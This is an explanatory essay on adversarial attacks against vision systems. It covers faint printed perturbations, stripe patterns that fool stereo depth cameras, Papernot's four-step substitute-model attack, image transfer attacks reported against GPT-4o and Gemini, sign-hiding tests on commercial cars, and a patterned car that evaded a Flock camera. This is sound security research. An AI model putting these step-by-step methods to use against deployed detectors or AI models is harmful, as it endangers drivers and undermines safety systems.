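In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) returned to invisible perturbations and repeated the print-and-photograph experiment with a different way of computing the gradient. Nobody can write an exact formula for what a printer and a phone do to a picture, so after each small step they printed the current version, photographed it and measured the model's loss on the photograph. They then computed the next step as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the sign of the gradient is usually right, and their attacks used only the sign.

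The classifier got none of the photographed images right when the attack had an L∞ limit of 4/255, a quarter of the largest limit Kurakin and colleagues used for their printed images. An ordinary attack under the same limit left half of the images correctly classified after printing.

But there were only six images, and the classifier had got one of them wrong before the attack. The pages were flat, markers guided the cropping, and the attacker could print and photograph with the same equipment at every step. Xu and colleagues also tested patches on rectangular surfaces in a driving simulator. With changes of at most 8/255, a detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 43.29% to 4.22%. But this was on 20 still scenes, and they left for future work the combination with EOT that would have to handle changing conditions. Printing and photographing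 alone do not force an attacker to make visible changes, but nobody in these studies has shown an equally faint pattern that keeps working as a real camera moves around it.

### Stripes that shift a stereo camera's depth

Some newer attacks need neither a faint pattern nor a gradient. They target stereo cameras, which many robots and some self-driving systems use to judge distance. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. For each point in the left picture, software looks for the best match in the right one and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

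depth = focal length × distance between the lenses ÷ shift

Suppose the lenses are 0.12 metres apart and the focal length is 700 pixels. An object 7 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels line up just as well, which correspond to distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres. The software may therefore calculate the wrong distance.

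Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control errors in stereo cameras' depth estimates. They trace the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. With a ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Three deep-learning models for estimating depth had a similar weakness. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. For this kind of test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

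Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can happen without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects also have repeating patterns. Her team's defences try to recognise the ambiguity and suppress the false depth, instead of training models on more examples of stripes.

Not every striped patch works. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports a test in which a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern was 7 metres from the camera, and the system estimated the distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. The paper concluded that small patches need a more carefully structured pattern, but the University of Florida's account says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The two teams tested different patterns and systems, so stripe spacing and the choice of software may explain the difference.

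An attacker who can reach the camera can fool it without using a pattern. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera and left the other lens clean. The camera had measured a marked part of the scene at close to its true distance with two clean covers, but with the scratched one it reported a false surface there, much closer to the camera.

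## Do the attacks work on deployed systems, and does anyone use them?

Companies rarely let outsiders see the internals of their models, so most real attacks have to be black-box. An attacker can craft adversarial examples on a substitute model, but this relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer has worked well against image classifiers hosted online and less well against cars.

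### Attacking through a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can submit images to a model and see only the label that comes back. Their attack has four steps:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit, and have the target model label them.
2. Train a substitute model on these labelled images.
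3. Create new images near the old ones, have the target label those too, and retrain the substitute. Repeat this several times.
4. Use the fast method on the substitute, and submit the results to the target.

The third step keeps the number of queries low. Each new image comes from an old one by the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

where F_y is the substitute's score for the label y that the target gave to x, and λ is the step size. The formula moves the image in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's label for the new image is especially informative. Every round doubles the collection, and 100 images become 800 after three rounds. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

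They tested the attack on three commercial services, from MetaMind, Amazon and Google, that automatically trained classifiers on data a customer uploaded. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, the Amazon model 96.19% and the Google model 88.94%. The Amazon and Google attacks took 800 queries each. In another attack on MetaMind, they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and the model misclassified 78.72% of the resulting adversarial examples.

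The services were real, but Papernot and colleagues had set up the models themselves, using the MNIST digits. They also allowed changes of up to ε = 0.3, which are plainly visible. The experiment showed that an attacker could succeed without access to the model's internals, but it did not test a system that anyone relied on or defended.

Papernot and colleagues explain transfer by comparing gradients. The fast method uses only the gradient's signs, so it would produce the same perturbation for any two models whose signs matched on an image. Using a statistical test, they found that the substitutes' signs were strongly correlated with the target's. The signs agreed most often on the pixels that matter for recognising each digit.

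The substitute does not have to match the target closely. In the earlier example of a linear model with 150,528 inputs, a perturbation that matched every sign shifted the total by about 47. If the substitute's signs match the target's for only 60% of the values, the other 40% push the wrong way, which leaves a fifth of the shift, or about 9.4. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by 0.12.

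This also means that a company gains little by hiding its model's gradient, because the attacker can use the substitute's. Training the target on adversarial examples helped more. With ε = 0.3 in both training and attack, only 1.31% of the examples designed on a substitute fooled the hardened digit classifier, but this rose to 10.30% when the attack used ε = 0.4.

Transfer still works against some much larger commercial models. Recent studies alter an image so that a vision-language model describes it as something the attacker chose. A 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, cited in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), reports in its title a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports lower rates for one version of the same attack: 65% on GPT-4o, 34% on GPT-5-mini, 53% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. The two papers may have used different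 substitute models and scoring, so the gap on GPT-4o does not show that the model became harder to fool.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer works less well on closed commercial models than on open ones, because the closed models differ more from the available substitutes. Its tests on commercial models, including GPT-5.4, therefore attacked several substitutes at once and varied the image during the attack. In all these studies, the attacker uploads an image file rather than showing the image to a camera.

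### Three sign attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether attacks transfer to cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models, which they call C1 to C4. By agreement with the manufacturers, they list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they tested.

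Wang's team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the sticker attack on detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, and attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks after consulting the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, against the models they were designed for.

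The team designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and used two kinds of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two substitutes, that makes 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

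All the cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run. The attacks hid the sign in two of the 30 combinations (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successes were against stop signs on C2 and worked on all three runs. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack, which had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers (18.9%). Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest (89.8%) and had fooled an unidentified commercial car in their own test, but it failed in all ten of its combinations.

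### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues think one major reason may be a feature they call spatial memorisation. A car with this feature stores a detected sign's type and position until it has driven past, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. To test for the feature, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 responded to the missing sign every time, and C1 never did.

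With this feature, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An appearing attack, which fakes a sign, has to work only once. If p₁ to pₘ are the chances of success at m separate moments, then

hiding = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

If an attack has an independent 80% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding an object at all five succeeds 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, while making one appear at least once succeeds 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of the time. The usual scoring method averages over video frames and would give both attacks 80%.

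Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors in a white-box setting, on the detectors the attacks were designed for. They measured the success rate at each distance up to 30 metres and used the formula to estimate how often the sign would stay hidden throughout an approach at 25 to 35 mph.

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average over distances | Estimate with memorisation |
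|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. The average success rate obscures this weakness, and a car with spatial memorisation would probably detect the sign at that closer range. Accounting for spatial memorisation raises the success rate of appearing attacks instead. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6% on the model it was designed for and 64.2% on average when transferred to six others. Their hiding attack succeeded only 12.4% of the time on those six.

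The formula treats the moments as independent, but successive views of the same sign are not. The road tests also fit the explanation poorly. C1, the only car without spatial memorisation, resisted all six attacks tried on it, and both successes were on C2, which has it. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps a detector that differed too much from the substitutes. The scoring may also have helped, because an attack on a stop sign failed if the display showed the sign before the car passed it, so even a brief detection might have made the attack a failure. Spatial memorisation probably makes hiding harder, but these results cannot show how many of the 28 failures it caused.

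Wang and colleagues tested only on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park where the speed limit was 5 mph. The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign under the team's formula. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Three runs are also too few to detect an attack that works only occasionally.

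The team estimates that its results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including the one the team did not test. The team also did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, although its analysis suggests that these attacks are the greater danger.

### What attackers do instead

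Experiments like these show what an attacker could do. To find out what attackers do in practice, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. But victims may not notice or report a successful attack.

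The researchers therefore turned to a security company that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a real company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, which they then examined closely.

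The attackers used simple tricks. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Some pages left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. These pages are adversarial examples by the broad definition, but they showed no sign that the attackers had computed gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain, because only the attackers know how they made the pages. Their sample also included only pages that left the detector unsure, so they would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently accept a fake page.

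With help from a co-author at Meta, Facebook's owner, they also describe why a substitute attack would be awkward against Facebook's spam filters. Before any model judges a post's content, other layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour. The first layer would tend to stop an attacker who sends hundreds of test images in a short time. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to collect the labels that Papernot's method needs.

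A 2021 competition shows how attackers weigh the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, and were ranked partly by how many queries they used. Four teams succeeded on every page, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors with substitute models, but decided this would take too many queries and used their knowledge of web page code instead. They submitted their last entry after 42 days, while one person working alone had finished in 12 days with 608 queries.

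Defenders do not seem very worried either. In a 2022 study, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defending machine learning against attacks, and the general response, as Apruzzese and colleagues summarise it, was "Why do so?" In a 2020 survey of 28 companies by Kumar and colleagues, most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks, and their main worry was poisoning. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection. These answers are better evidence of companies' priorities than of what attackers do, because a company that is not looking for these attacks is unlikely to find them.

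More recent work has not changed this conclusion much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search.

### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026, a public test against a Flock Safety camera came closer to the scenario that researchers had imagined. Flock Safety is an American company whose roadside cameras read licence plates and record other details of passing cars. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026).

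Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reports that he had already run about 31 million tests, and that his patterns had beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He says he wants people to be able to opt out of automated tracking.

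Swearingen announced that the test had worked. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera recorded the Toyota but did not classify it as a car. The report relied on his own account of a single test, and the video had not yet been released. He was also raising money to develop patterned clothing, and he kept his strongest patterns private so that camera companies could not prepare defences.

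The follow-up in September was less impressive. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera still detected the Yaris when only its body was covered, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team had to cover the windows too, which blocked the driver's view, before the camera failed to respond. Carscoops called the result "wildly impractical" and noted that people would spot the car very easily.

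The test shows that a physical pattern can sometimes defeat a deployed commercial camera whose internals the attacker does not know. It gives no success rate and no evidence that the same pattern would work on other systems. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails on several others, and that he was still looking for one that works on many.

Gilmer and colleagues predicted that people with a real goal would choose simpler means, and most of Flock's opponents have done so. Anderson's review of local news found vandalism of the cameras in at least 36 states, where people sawed them down, painted over them or shot at them. A man in Minnesota regularly blocks one by holding up a sign on a long pole. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear* reports that drivers also use maps to avoid the cameras and discuss tinted or reflective plate covers. Many of the vandals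 want to get rid of the cameras for everyone, not just drive past unrecorded, so the maps and plate covers are closer to what Gilmer and colleagues had in mind.

Carscoops reports that Benn Jordan, a journalist, demonstrated a licence plate sticker that confuses the software but leaves the plate readable to people. Gilmer and colleagues had dismissed a similar scenario because a misread plate would go to a human reviewer. This objection is weaker for a camera network that, by Anderson's account, records billions of plates a month, far too many for people to check. A driver who wants to avoid the software without attracting police attention has good reason to prefer a subtle change. But the sticker only has to look innocent to a passing officer, which is a much looser requirement than a small Lp norm.
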